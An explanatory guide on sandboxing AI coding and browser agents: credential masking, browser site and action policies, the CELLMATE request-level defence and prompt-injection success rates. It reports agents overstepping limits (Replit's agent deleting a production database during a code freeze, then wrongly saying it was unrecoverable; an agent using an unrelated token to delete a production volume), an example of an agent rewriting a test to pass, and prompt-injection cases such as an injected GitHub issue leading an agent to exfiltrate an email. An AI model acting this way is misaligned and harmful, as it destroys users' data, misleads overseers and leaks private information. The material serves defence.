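A policy can handle a credential in three ways:

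| Method | What the command gets | Can the command log in? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the environment variable | No variable | No |
| Deny the file | An error when it opens the file | No |
| Mask the credential | A placeholder | Yes, at permitted hosts |

Removal and denial suit credentials that the task doesn't need. Alice's tests never publish a package, for example, so they can run without her npm token. In Claude Code, she can set either rule under `sandbox.credentials` with the mode `deny`. Any settings file can add a `deny` entry, and no other file can cancel it. If one file masks a variable and another denies it, Claude Code denies it.

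Masking is for a credential that a command has to use. Suppose Alice wants Claude to open pull requests with `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, which reads a token from the variable `GH_TOKEN`. She puts this in her user settings:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["api.github.com", "registry.npmjs.org"],
      "tlsTerminate": {}
    },
    "credentials": {
      "envVars": [
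        { "name": "GH_TOKEN", "mode": "mask",
          "injectHosts": ["api.github.com"] },
        { "name": "NPM_TOKEN", "mode": "deny" }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

When Claude runs `gh` on Linux, the token takes this route:

1. Claude Code creates a random placeholder for the session and gives it to the command as `GH_TOKEN`.
2. `gh` puts the placeholder in a request to `api.github.com`, where the real token would normally go.
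3. The proxy confirms that the host is on the allowed list, then decrypts the request.
4. Because `injectHosts` names `api.github.com`, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token.
5. The proxy encrypts the request again and sends it to GitHub, which accepts it as Alice's.

If a malicious test reads `GH_TOKEN` and sends it to the npm registry, the registry receives a useless placeholder. But if the test sends a request to `api.github.com`, the proxy will insert the real token. Masking therefore stops the test from stealing the token but not from using it during the session. Docker's sandboxes give SSH keys the same partial protection by forwarding ssh-agent to commands.

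### Requirements and gaps in masking

Anthropic's design depends on several settings:

- The proxy must terminate TLS. Otherwise GitHub receives the placeholder and rejects the login, though the real token stays safe.
- Each host in `injectHosts` must also be an allowed domain. If Alice leaves out `injectHosts`, the proxy inserts the token in requests to every allowed domain, so the registry could receive her GitHub token.
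- The masking entries must come from user settings, managed settings or the `--settings` option. Claude Code ignores them in a project's files, because a repository could otherwise direct the user's token to a host of its choice.

This example may fail on a Mac because `gh`, `gcloud` and `terraform` are written in Go, and Anthropic warns that Go tools may be unable to verify certificates under Seatbelt. It suggests running them outside the sandbox, where they have the user's full access and stored credentials.

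Claude Code can also mask a token stored in a file. On Linux and WSL2, commands read a copy with the placeholder in it, and an `extract` pattern can limit the replacement to the secret so tools can still parse the rest. On macOS, commands can't read the file at all. If the pattern finds nothing on Linux, Claude Code leaves the real file readable by default, so a small change in the file's format could expose the token. Setting `onExtractNoMatch` to `deny` prevents this. Masking works only for single files. If an entry names a folder or contains a wildcard, Claude Code denies access to the files it covers.

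Each request to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, carries a signature calculated from the secret key. Replacing the placeholder would leave the signature wrong, so the proxy signs the request again. This works only if the user masks both the key's ID and the secret. The proxy can't re-sign streaming uploads or presigned URLs (links with a signature built in), so those requests fail.

The proxy also works poorly for database passwords. Most database drivers don't use it, so it can't insert the real value. A throwaway test database is still the better option for Alice's `.env` file.

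Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy that overwrites the login header of any request to a service's listed domains. GitHub's list has six domains, including the one for sharing text snippets. A separate experimental feature replaces a placeholder with the real value wherever it appears in a request, including the body. A command could presumably read the real value by putting the placeholder in text that the service stores and shows again, so the feature is safest with hosts that don't repeat what they receive.

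### Tokens that limit themselves

A masked token still has all the rights GitHub gave it. GitHub can restrict those rights itself, and it can check the repository and action in each request, which Claude Code's default proxy can't do. GitHub's restrictions also apply if someone steals the token and uses it from another computer.

A token's scope is the set of resources and actions for which the service accepts it. GitHub's fine-grained personal access tokens let the owner choose repositories, set permissions for each kind of data, and pick an expiry date. Alice could create a token that expires the next day and can only read code and open pull requests in `shop`. If a malicious test used the token to request another private repository, GitHub would refuse.

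In the Nx theft, the attackers could not have made victims' private repositories public with GitHub tokens that lacked administrative rights. Most of the leaked tokens still worked the next day, but tokens that lasted only a few hours would have expired by then.

Expiry does not protect a token while it is still valid, and malicious code can use the token within seconds. Scope is also limited by how finely the service lets an owner divide access. For example, an agent that needs to comment on one GitLab issue may have to hold a token for the whole project.

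The login that creates new tokens should stay outside the sandbox, since a command that can request new tokens can keep its access after the old one expires. Docker can fetch a token by running `gh auth token` on the host, and its proxy keeps a copy for 55 minutes by default. That limit doesn't apply to a leaked token, which works until it expires or Alice revokes it.

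## Browser agents: which sites, sessions and actions to restrict

When Alice asks an agent to do something on github.com in her own browser, GitHub treats the agent's requests as hers because the browser is already logged in. Masking her GitHub token or making it expire soon doesn't prevent this. A policy for a browser agent therefore has to limit which sites the agent can use, which logins it has there, and what it can do with them.

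### Why the same-origin policy doesn't restrain an agent

Browsers separate websites by origin, the combination of scheme, host and port in a page's address. Only the first address below has the same origin as `https://shop.example/reviews`.

| Address | Same origin? |
|---|---|
| `https://shop.example/checkout` | Yes, because the path doesn't count |
| `http://shop.example/reviews` | No, the scheme differs |
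| `https://pay.shop.example/reviews` | No, the host differs |
| `https://shop.example:8443/reviews` | No, the port differs |

Under the same-origin policy, code from one origin generally can't read data from another. If Alice has her bank open in one tab and a recipe site in another, a script on the recipe site can request her bank statement, but the browser won't let the script read the response. Chrome also has Site Isolation, which runs different sites in separate processes.

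These protections apply to the code in web pages, but an agent works through a browser extension or the browser itself, so it can read both tabs and click and type as Alice would. If it reads the bank statement and types the balance into a comment box on the recipe site, the browser treats this as if Alice had copied the text herself. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, a post from Google's Chrome security team, warns that a compromised agent with access to every site effectively bypasses Site Isolation.

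*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of this kind on Operator, an earlier browser agent from OpenAI. The user asked the agent to investigate an issue in a public GitHub project where anyone could post. An attacker had written instructions in the issue that led the agent to copy the user's private email address from Hacker News, where the user was logged in, and send it to the attacker's site. The same-origin policy did not block this, because no script read another site's data.

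A single page can also contain content from more than one origin. A shop may show an advert in an iframe, a frame that displays content from another address. The shop's scripts can't read an advert from another origin, but an agent's screenshot of the page includes both the shop's content and the advert.

Blocking all reading across sites would remove much of what people want from these agents, so a policy has to choose which sites' content the agent may combine. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* suggests using its browser extension to compare content across several tabs. OpenAI has added a similar ability to its own Chrome extension, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*.

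### What to withhold

Most tasks need only one or two sites and few of the browser's features. The table lists what a policy should deny unless the task requires it.

| Resource | What could go wrong | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday browser profile | The agent has every login, saved password and history entry in it | Use another profile or a logged-out session |
| Mail | The agent can read private messages and reset links for other accounts | Block the site |
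| Banking, health and government sites | The agent can move money or expose records | Block the sites |
| Password manager | One store opens every other account | Deny access to the store; let the manager fill in single logins |
| Browser settings and extensions | The agent can remove its own limits or add a program that reads every page | Deny |
| History and unrelated tabs | They reveal searches and internal addresses | Deny, or ask each time |
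| `file://` pages | The browser can display local files | Deny |
| `localhost` and private addresses | Local services may not need a password | Deny, except for a server under test |
| Remote-debugging port | Another program can control the browser | Keep it closed |
| Downloads | The user may later open or run a harmful file | Ask |
| Uploads | A local file goes to a website | Ask for each file |

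Email needs a stricter rule than most sites because it can be used to get into other accounts. An agent that can read a user's email can request a password reset on a shopping site and open the reset link.

A `file://` address makes the browser show a file from the computer, which bypasses the path rules that Alice wrote for her coding agent, such as `Read(~/.aws/**)`. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* tells users to turn on "Allow access to file URLs" in Chrome if a task has to upload a file. Alice can turn it off afterwards. Old password exports are also a risk. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, a notice about its discontinued browser, tells people who exported their passwords to delete the file after importing it, because anyone who opens it can read them.

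Developer tools can control Chrome through its remote-debugging port. A program that connects to this port can read pages and cookies and operate the tabs. If Alice starts her everyday browser with the port open, a coding agent that can reach `localhost` may gain access to all her logged-in accounts without reading her profile's files. For automated tests, she should start a separate browser with an empty profile.

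Rules about websites depend on other limits on the agent. Meng and colleagues built a system that controls web requests, but they assume that the agent can't change browser settings, read local files or use developer tools. They suggest that organisations enforce those limits through Chrome's administrative policies.

### Choosing a session

Browsers can keep several profiles, each with its own cookies, saved passwords, history and extensions. Alice can give an agent her everyday profile, a separate one, or a session with no logins.

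| | Everyday profile | Separate profile | Logged-out session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins | All of Alice's | Only those she adds | None at the start |
| Saved passwords and history | Alice's own | Only what she saves there | None at the start |
| Suitable tasks | Work across several accounts | Work in one account | Research on public pages |
| What a hijacked agent could misuse | Every open account | The accounts in that profile | Public forms, and anything the agent has already read |

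A separate browser profile is a good default for a task that needs one login. Alice creates the profile, installs the agent's extension only there, and signs in to one shop. If an injected instruction sends the agent to her mail, the agent reaches a login page instead of her inbox. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a separate profile without banking, healthcare or government accounts. Alice should leave browser syncing off, since it can copy passwords and history from her everyday profile into the new one.

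The separation applies only inside the browser. A coding agent with shell access may be able to read the folders where Chrome stores both profiles, so file rules denying access to those folders are still needed.

A logged-out session suits public pages. The browser built into the ChatGPT desktop app doesn't use the user's Chrome profile, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. The user can still sign in to sites there, and should clear the cookies before a task that needs no login. OpenAI also has agents that work in remote browsers. Its *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes one for supported public websites. Its *ChatGPT agent* describes another that keeps cookies between sessions, so a login from an earlier task may still be there.

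Even a logged-out browser on Alice's laptop can try to open her test database's control page on `localhost`, or an office site that trusts everyone on the network. A remote browser on OpenAI's servers has another advantage here, since it presumably can't reach either.

Some tasks need the user's own session. OpenAI's example is updating an account in Salesforce, a customer database, from call notes. For public pages and local development servers, OpenAI advises using the built-in browser first.

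When a task needs a login, the agent doesn't have to handle the password. ChatGPT agent pauses and lets the user take over its remote browser, and OpenAI says it captures no screenshots while the user is in control. 1Password's integration for Claude fills in the login, and Anthropic says passwords and one-time codes never reach the model. Both methods protect the password, but a hijacked agent can still use the account, as with a masked token.

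### Rules for whole sites

The simplest rule allows or blocks a site by its domain. OpenAI's extension prompts the user before it uses each new host, and the user can allow the host for the current chat, allow it permanently or decline. Users can also keep lists of allowed and blocked domains. The setting "always allow browser content" removes these prompts, and OpenAI labels it an elevated risk. The extension prompts for access to browser history every time, with no option to allow it permanently.

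These prompts are the extension's own checks. During installation, Chrome asks the user to grant much broader permissions, including reading and changing data on all websites. The limit on sites therefore depends on OpenAI's software working correctly.

According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Claude's extension has three modes:

- In "Manually approve", the user approves each action or allows all actions on a website. An older version of the side panel instead shows a plan with a list of sites, and Claude has to ask before it uses any others.
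- In "Automatically approve", an automatic check reviews each action, and Claude asks only when needed. This is the default in the newer side panel.
- In "Skip all approvals", Claude neither pauses nor checks its actions.

Claude can't open adult sites or known piracy sites, and it asks before it opens financial ones. Anthropic admits that its lists of these sites are probably incomplete. It doesn't name mail as a category, so Alice has to keep Claude away from her mail herself.

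Organisations can set an allowlist and a blocklist of sites for Claude, and users can't override the blocklist. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* explains that the lists control where Claude can go and act. If an employee types a blocked address into the browser built into Claude's desktop app, the page opens but Claude's tools don't work on it. Anthropic recommends starting with a short allowlist.

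A site rule covers everything on the site. If Alice allows GitLab so that an agent can comment on one issue, the agent can also open the page where she manages her SSH keys. Narrowing the rule from a domain to an origin doesn't help, since both pages have the same origin.

### Separate rights to read and act

Google's design for the Gemini agent in Chrome divides access differently. For each task, Chrome keeps two sets of origins. The agent may read pages from the read-only set, and it may also click and type on pages from the read-writable set. Google calls these Agent Origin Sets. They work like this:

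1. The model that plans the task proposes a site.
2. A separate gating function decides whether the site's origin is relevant to the task. It doesn't receive web content, so an injected instruction can't influence it directly.
3. Chrome gives the model content only from origins in the two sets. If a page contains an advert from another origin, the model doesn't receive the advert.
4. If the agent or a page tries to move to a new origin, a model checks whether it is relevant before Chrome opens it.

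For a shopping task, a policy could give the agent read-only access to a review site, read and write access to the shop, and no access to other sites. An injected instruction in a review then couldn't make the agent post a comment on the review site or open the user's bank site.

Reading a page can also send data out, because a URL can contain text. An agent could add Alice's email address to the end of a URL and open it, and the site's owner would find the email address in the server logs. Google therefore allows URLs that the model writes itself only if they are known and public.

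Parker reports that the first version tracked only the read-writable set, so it didn't yet limit reading separately. Google Cloud later said that Chrome's auto browse feature is limited to relevant origins, but didn't say whether Chrome now tracks both sets.

The gating function can also misjudge which sites are relevant. The Claude and ChatGPT extensions leave more of this choice to the user, who knows the purpose of the task but may approve a site without much thought.

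### Rules for buying, sending, deleting and signing in

An action rule applies on every site. For example, a user may let an agent fill in forms anywhere but want to approve every purchase. The table compares the three vendors' published rules. Google's are from December 2025.

| Action | Gemini in Chrome | Claude in Chrome | ChatGPT's browser tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | Tries to get approval, or leaves the last step to the user | Prohibited | Ask first |
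| Send a message | Tries to get approval, or leaves the last step to the user | Follows the mode | Ask before sharing personal information |
| Delete | May count as a consequential action, which needs approval | Permanent deletion prohibited | Ask first |
| Sign in | Asks before using Google Password Manager | Can use 1Password's integration | The user signs in, or the agent uses an existing session |

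The ChatGPT entries for buying, deleting and sharing information come from OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*. OpenAI's rules have changed with its products. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, the agent in Atlas, the browser that OpenAI retired in August 2026, couldn't download files or install extensions. Willison, a software developer, quoted another rule that barred the agent from using saved passwords. The Chrome extension that replaced Atlas can download files in its Work mode, according to International Business Times Australia.

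Anthropic's permissions and safety guides are inconsistent in places. The permissions guide says that Claude needs explicit permission to enter sensitive information on a website, while the safety guide says that Claude is prohibited from entering it. The permissions guide also says that Claude never pauses in "Skip all approvals" mode, but then lists actions that need permission in every mode. Until Anthropic clarifies this, it is safer to assume that Claude won't ask before taking those actions in "Skip all approvals" mode.

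Some action rules are easier to enforce than others. Chrome can reliably ask before a sign-in with Google Password Manager because Chrome supplies the password. It can also check a site against a list of banks. A purchase is harder to detect because the button that completes it may say "Continue", and on another site that button may only open the next page. That may be why Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, but says outright that it will ask before signing in.

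Google and Anthropic both use a model to check individual actions. Google's model receives only a description of each proposed action, which protects it from instructions on the page but gives it less information about what a button does. Anthropic's automatic check can use the latest screenshot, which provides more context but may also contain text that an attacker put on the page.

### From a click to an HTTP request

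A browser agent's tools are mostly clicks, key presses and page loads. The same click tool can open an email or delete one. A rule for a coding agent can name a file, but a rule that allows clicks at one point on the screen and forbids them at another would be useless, because the page may change. Meng and colleagues call this mismatch the semantic gap.

In a test of Browser Use, a program for running browser agents, a rule blocked direct navigation to Hacker News. The rule applied only to the navigation tool, so the agent reached the site by searching for it on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result.

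Their solution is to check the HTTP request that a click produces. HTTP is the protocol in which browsers ask websites for pages and send them changes. On GitLab, adding an SSH key to an account produces this request, whichever button or shortcut the agent uses:

```
POST https://gitlab.com/-/user_settings/ssh_keys
```

An HTTP request identifies a browser agent's action much better than the position of a click does. `GET` normally fetches a page, while `POST` normally sends a change to the site. CELLMATE, a Chrome extension, intercepts these requests inside the browser, so it doesn't need to decrypt traffic as a network proxy would.

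A rule that checks only the page's address would be weaker, because a click on the page for issue 745 might send a request to another part of GitLab. Some sites also use one address for many actions and put the details in the request body, so CELLMATE's rules can match the body too.

Policy authors need to know what each request does. The researchers propose that each website publish an "agent sitemap", which gives every security-relevant request a name. Part of their sitemap for Amazon looks like this:

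| Request | Name |
|---|---|
| `GET` to the basket page | `ViewCart` |
| `POST` to the basket | `UpdateCart` |
| `POST` to the address that places an order | `PlaceOrder` |

A policy then allows, denies or sets a condition on each named action. Suppose the user asks the agent to check out if the total is no more than $50:

1. A model reads the user's request and picks the site and the policies that the task needs. It receives no web pages, so an injected instruction can't affect its choice.
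2. The user sees the chosen policies and the $50 limit, and confirms or changes them. They then stay fixed until the user updates them.
3. While the agent shops, the extension reads the total from the checkout page and keeps it up to date.
4. When the agent clicks the order button, the extension intercepts the `PlaceOrder` request and compares the saved total with the limit.
5. If the total is too high, the request never leaves the browser.

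A price limit alone would let the agent place two $49 orders, so CELLMATE can also count requests and allow only one. The extension might also check an old total against the limit if the agent changes a quantity and immediately checks out. The prototype slows down rapid actions to reduce this risk, but full protection needs support from the website.

The total is also awkward to find. In the Amazon example, the extension reads it from the fourth line of a table on the checkout page, so an added discount line could make the extension read the wrong number. Meng and colleagues suggest that websites give the total a permanent label.

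### What the CELLMATE tests measured

The researchers tested how well models choose policies and whether the extension enforces them.

The first test used 209 tasks written for shops, travel sites and code hosts, and two people labelled the smallest set of policies each task needed. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all models from 2025, chose exactly that set in at least 94% of tasks in every category. The models did less well on tasks that also required a value such as a price limit. On the 32 shopping tasks of this type, Claude Opus 4.5 got 31 right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 26.

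One model confused a wish list with a shopping basket. Others granted an extra permission or left out one that the task needed. As with file rules, an extra permission is harder to notice than a missing one.

The second test used two GitLab tasks, commenting on an issue and upvoting one, from WASP, a public benchmark of prompt injections against browser agents. The researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, so they replaced it with 12 scripts that directly attempted the attacker's goals, such as stealing access tokens, deleting a project and adding an SSH key. CELLMATE blocked all 12.

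That result shows that the extension can enforce a policy when no part of the agent is trustworthy. But every attack needed an action that the policy prohibited, so the result doesn't show whether the policy was narrow enough. The policies let the agent read and write GitLab issues, whereas Christodorescu and colleagues would limit it to the comment box of the one issue that the user named.

The approach has other gaps:

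- Websites have to write and maintain the sitemaps. Meng and colleagues wrote one by hand for 51 GitLab functions.
- CELLMATE refuses sites unrelated to the task, but if a sitemap is incomplete, it "falls back to the status quo". A request missing from the sitemap therefore seems to go through.
- It doesn't check WebSockets, a type of connection that many sites use for live updates.
- Another browser extension could interfere with its blocking.

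CELLMATE slowed browsing slightly. A series of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without it, 14.94 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries and 16.02 seconds with 300 entries.

### How often prompt injections succeed

The other way to test a browser agent is to measure how often an attack gets the model to act. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude in Chrome with Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, succeeded less than 0.08% of the time. That figure reflects the safeguards around the model as well as the model itself. The internal test combined attack techniques already known to work. Anthropic's safety guide doesn't give the number of attempts, the tasks or the permission mode.

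A rate of 0.08% is one success in 1,250 attempts. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker who reached 1,000 sessions would have about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic warns that new techniques may emerge, and these might work more often than the known ones in the test.

Older results were much worse, though they aren't directly comparable. When Meng and colleagues repeated the WASP benchmark, attackers reached their goal in just under 17% of attempts against OpenAI's o1 and in under 7% against GPT-4o and two Claude 3 models. WASP's attacks don't adapt to the model, so these figures may understate how often a persistent attacker could have succeeded.

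Google tests its agent continuously with automatically generated malicious sites, but Parker gives no success rate.

When attacks rarely succeed, a policy has to stop a hijacked agent less often. But the damage the agent can do after a successful attack still depends on the sites, logins and actions available to it.

### A policy for filling a basket

Suppose Alice wants a desk lamp. She has an account at `bigstore.example` and gives the agent this task: "Compare the price of this lamp at three shops. If Bigstore is cheapest and charges no more than $50, put one in my basket there. Don't buy it."

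The agent needs to read pages at all three shops and make one change at Bigstore. A full policy, described in plain language, might look like this. None of the products above accepts it in this form.

```
Session
  Separate profile, signed in to bigstore.example only

Sites
  https://lamps.example          GET requests only
  https://homely.example         GET requests only
  https://img.bigstore.example   images only
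  https://bigstore.example       only these requests:
    GET  /search*       allow
    GET  /product/*     allow
    GET  /basket        allow
    POST /basket/add    allow once, for one lamp at $50 or less

Browser
  Other tabs, history, saved passwords    deny
  Settings, extensions, debugging port    deny
  Downloads, uploads, file:// pages       deny
  localhost and private addresses         deny

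Everything else                           deny
```

Alice limits the two comparison shops to `GET` requests instead of banning clicks there, so the agent can still choose a colour or open the next page of results if the shop uses `GET` for these. Some sites break the convention that `GET` changes nothing, for example by using it for a log-out link. This matters little at the comparison shops because Alice isn't logged in to either. At Bigstore, where she is logged in, the policy lists each request.

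The image host has its own line because shops often store pictures at a different address. CELLMATE's example policy for Amazon has a similar list that also includes every host under an advertising domain. Alice leaves adverts out because the agent doesn't need them and they can contain injected instructions.

The policy would treat some likely requests as follows:

| What the agent tries | Result | Reason |
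|---|---|---|
| Opens the lamp's page at Homely | Allowed | `GET` request |
| Adds the lamp to a basket at Homely | Refused | `POST` request |
| Adds one lamp for $42 at Bigstore | Allowed | Matches the basket rule |
| Adds a second lamp | Refused | The rule allows one addition |
| Places the order | Refused | No rule allows it |
| Changes Alice's delivery address | Refused | No rule allows it |
| Opens Alice's mail | Refused | The site isn't listed, and the profile has no mail login |
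| Puts Alice's name in the address of a Homely page | Allowed | `GET` request to a permitted site |
| Adds a different $45 lamp because a review told it to | Allowed | Matches the basket rule |

Homely's owner could read Alice's name in the shop's server records, but someone who had only posted a review on the site couldn't. A stricter rule could limit the agent to addresses that Alice supplies or that appear as links on the shop's pages. Alice could prevent the last problem by putting the lamp's product number in the basket rule, if the request to add an item includes that number.

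Alice can get fairly close to this policy with Claude in Chrome. She creates the separate profile, chooses "Manually approve" and allows the two comparison shops. At Bigstore, she approves one action at a time. Anthropic's ban on purchases fits the task. If she chose "Allow all for this website" at Bigstore instead, no rule would stop the agent from changing her delivery address.

She could also have the agent fill the basket while logged out, so that a hijacked agent would have no account to misuse. Many shops keep a basket for visitors who haven't signed in and add it to their account when they do. Alice could then sign in, check the lamp and pay.

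If the agent reports that Bigstore is cheapest, Alice might reply, "Now order it." The new task needs more access, but the agent's context now contains text from three shops, including reviews by strangers. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that clearing the context before granting new rights is secure, though the agent loses what it has learned. That loss would be very small here because the lamp is already in the basket. Alice can place the order herself, or start a new session that can open only the basket and the checkout.

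## Harm through access the task requires

The policy for Alice's shopping agent would have let it put the wrong lamp in her basket, because the policy controlled whether the agent got access but not what it did with that access. Rules for files, commands and networks have the same limit.

Alice's coding agent needs to read her source code, connect to GitHub, run a build and edit files in `services`. It can do harm with any of these permissions, but she can't deny them without stopping the work.

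### Private data and permitted destinations

Suppose an agent's rules let it read `services/api/orders.js`, which is confidential, and let its commands connect to `api.github.com`. If a prompt injection leads the agent to post the file in a public issue, these rules won't stop it, because they allow both the read and the connection.

Developers usually allow three kinds of host that can both serve the task and leak data:

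| Destination | Why the agent needs it | How private data can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Code host | To fetch code and open pull requests | In a public repository, issue or comment |
| Package registry | To download dependencies | In a published package, or in the address of a request |
| Model API | To send the model the files it works on | In a transcript, or in a request that a command makes |

A domain rule applies to every account on the domain, so a command could send data to an account Alice doesn't own, even if she masks her own token. OpenAI's sample profile for Codex allows `*.github.com` and `api.openai.com`. The profile applies to commands, not to the harness's own connection to the model, so a project that doesn't call OpenAI's API can presumably leave out `api.openai.com`.

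Alice could try to list safe web addresses instead of whole hosts, but Christodorescu and colleagues argue that nobody can list them all in practice. They also describe an attack in which Claude Code ran a network diagnostic command without approval, and the command leaked a secret through its host name lookup. Their fix is to restrict such commands to approved domains.

A harness or proxy that can read outgoing traffic can also scan it for secrets. This works well for keys with a recognisable format, but Alice's database password may be an ordinary word, and confidential source code has no special format. A scanner that searches for the exact password will miss it if a program encodes it or sends it in pieces, as in the two attacks that succeeded against Commey's system. Scanning is still useful against accidental leaks, such as a token that the agent includes in a commit.

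Keeping private data and outside destinations in separate sessions is safer. Alice could have the agent download packages in a session that can't read her confidential code, then work on that code in a session whose commands have no network access. She could also replace real customer records with invented ones. The model's provider would still receive whatever the agent reads.

### A file the compiler needs and the agent must not see

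*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a harder problem from research software. Roy, a researcher at the University of Iowa, uses Claude Code on a flow solver, a program that solves equations for fluid motion. Research groups often build such solvers by adding their own models of materials and chemical reactions to open-source code. These models may be unpublished, or their licence may let a group publish results but not share the algorithms.

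The agent edits the solver, builds it and uses the compiler's error messages to correct its edits. The compiler has to open the model files, but if the agent opens them, their contents go into a transcript that leaves the machine. Roy therefore wanted a rule that lets the compiler, but not the agent, read these files.

Four controls were available to an ordinary user without administrator rights:

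| Control | What it can specify | Does it enforce anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Container | A user account and the folders it can see | Yes |
| Permission rules | The text of a command, or a path | Yes |
| Shell sandbox | A path | Yes |
| Instruction file | The purpose of a read | No |

None of the enforced controls can specify which program may read a file. The compiler runs under the same account as the agent, in the same container, as a child of the agent's shell. If the sandbox blocks access to the model files, the build fails. If Roy exempts the build commands from the sandbox, the agent can run the compiler in a mode that prints the source code.

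Roy listed 15 routes by which a protected file could reach the agent and worked out which controls would refuse each one. The container refused none of them, because the files were in the project folder. The other two controls divided the routes like this:

| Refused by | Number of routes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules and sandbox | 2 | A direct read from the shell |
| Sandbox only | 7 | A script that opens the file itself |
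| Permission rules only | 1 | The Read tool |
| Neither | 5 | The compiler's printing mode, an editable build recipe, version history, an MCP server, a hook |

This table is based mostly on reasoning from the rules and Anthropic's documentation. Roy saw Claude Code refuse two of the routes in a test with decoy files but did not run the other 13, and no second person assessed the routes. Some entries may also depend on the Claude Code version. For example, Roy says the permission rules don't cover a file that a shell loop reads through `<`, but Anthropic's documentation describes a check on such files. The five routes in the last row are harder to block because each uses a program that the rules already allow.

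Forbidding more commands didn't close these gaps. Over five weeks, Roy's list grew from 14 rules to 586. Its four revisions added 118, 13, 4 and 0 new command names, so the list seemed nearly complete, but it still had to allow the compiler because the build needed it. In seven weeks of ordinary work, Claude Code refused 64 commands. Roy classed only four of them as attempts to reach a protected file, though that count is a lower bound.

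Even a rule that could identify which program is reading a file would not be enough. Roy discusses a 2026 system that tracks which process started which, so the compiler inherits the agent's restrictions and the build fails. Exempting the compiler fixes the build but lets the agent run the compiler and read its output.

Some of that output is unavoidable. An error message may quote the line that caused the error. The finished program contains the models' numerical constants, and debugging information can add file paths and line numbers. Roy accepts the error messages and says the compiler route remains open.

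A broker, meaning a separate trusted program that runs the build for the agent, can come close to the rule Roy wanted:

1. A second user account owns the protected files and keeps them outside the agent's filesystem.
2. The agent asks for a build of a particular revision of its code and can't add any other options.
3. The second account runs the build with a recipe that the agent can't edit.
4. A filter returns only the results that the agent needs.

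How much leaks depends on the filter. Returning only "passed" or "failed" leaves the agent with no error message to learn from, but returning the whole message may give it a line of protected code. A person also has to maintain the recipe. Roy recommends a broker when the protected files rarely change and are separate from the code the agent edits.

A group could also give the agent a stand-in model with the same inputs and outputs but invented physics. The agent could then read every file and error message in its own build, and a person could build the final version with the real model. The stand-in wouldn't help with faults that appear only when the solver uses the real model.

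### Two deletions of production data

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, an online coding service. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which the agent was not supposed to change anything. According to his company, SaaStr, he had warned it eleven times in capital letters.

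The agent had permission to change the database because it needed one for development, and SaaStr's team hadn't realised that production used the same one. A login that worked only on a separate development database would have prevented the deletion, even if the agent ignored the warnings. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to.

The second deletion happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The company was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, quoted in the blog IP Carrier (2026), says the agent was working in staging, a test copy of the live service, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found a Railway token in an unrelated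 file and used it to delete the production volume.

Crane says that PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove custom domains. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account, explains that the token had access to everything in the user's account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab admits that its set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. The tokens would have limited the agent differently:

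| Token | What it can reach | Would it have prevented the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Every workspace the user belongs to | No, this was the token the agent used |
| Workspace | One workspace | Only if production was in a different one |
| Project, limited to staging | The staging environment of one project | Yes |
| Project, limited to production | The production environment of one project | Probably not |

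The last row matters because a token for managing a live site's domains needs access to production. Railway's account, workspace and project tokens limit where a program can act, but apparently not what it can do there, such as changing a domain or deleting a volume. Abdelwahab mentions granular permissions only for OAuth, which lets a user grant an outside app particular rights. The safest option for the staging task was therefore to give the agent a token for staging alone and store the domain token out of its reach.

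A file rule might have hidden the domain token, since the agent didn't need it. The published accounts don't identify the folder it was in. A policy that denies access to the home folder would have protected the token if it was stored there, but not if it was inside the project.

### Edits that follow every rule

Suppose `orderTotal` should multiply the number of items by the price, but it adds them instead. A test catches the error:

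```js
expect(orderTotal(3, 5)).toBe(15);
```

Alice asks the agent to make the test pass. It changes the test:

```js
expect(orderTotal(3, 5)).toBe(8);
```

The test now passes, but customers still pay the wrong amount. The agent edited a project file and ran a permitted command, so a policy that allows changes to tests would block neither action.

Alice can deny `Edit(tests/**)` when the task is to repair source code. This prevents the change above, but the agent could still make `orderTotal` return 15 for those two inputs and leave the error in place for all others. A second test with different numbers would catch that. Alice can't use this rule when the task is to write tests, because the agent then needs permission to edit those files.

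Adding a bad dependency is another harmful edit. One changed line in `package.json` may bring in thousands of lines of code that Alice has never seen. SaaStr says that agents often choose packages without considering security flaws, licences or maintenance, but it gives no measurements. Alice can deny edits to `package.json` and add packages herself. She can then inspect each package first, but she still has to decide whether it is trustworthy.

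### What each remedy covers

The table compares six remedies. A "yes" applies only if the remedy is set up properly.

| Remedy | Leak to a permitted host | File needed by the build | Deletion with a broad credential | Harmful edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate environment | Only if it contains invented data | Only with a stand-in file | Yes | Delays the harm until release |
| Read-only replica | No | No | Yes | No |
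| Backup or undo | No | No | Restores the data | Restores the code |
| Review before merge | No | No | No | Often |
| Approval for irreversible actions | Only if the prompt shows the data and the recipient | No | If the prompt shows the real target | No |
| Information-flow control | Yes, where it can track the data | Yes, but it may also hide error messages | Not if the agent simply made a mistake | Only if untrusted text caused the edit |

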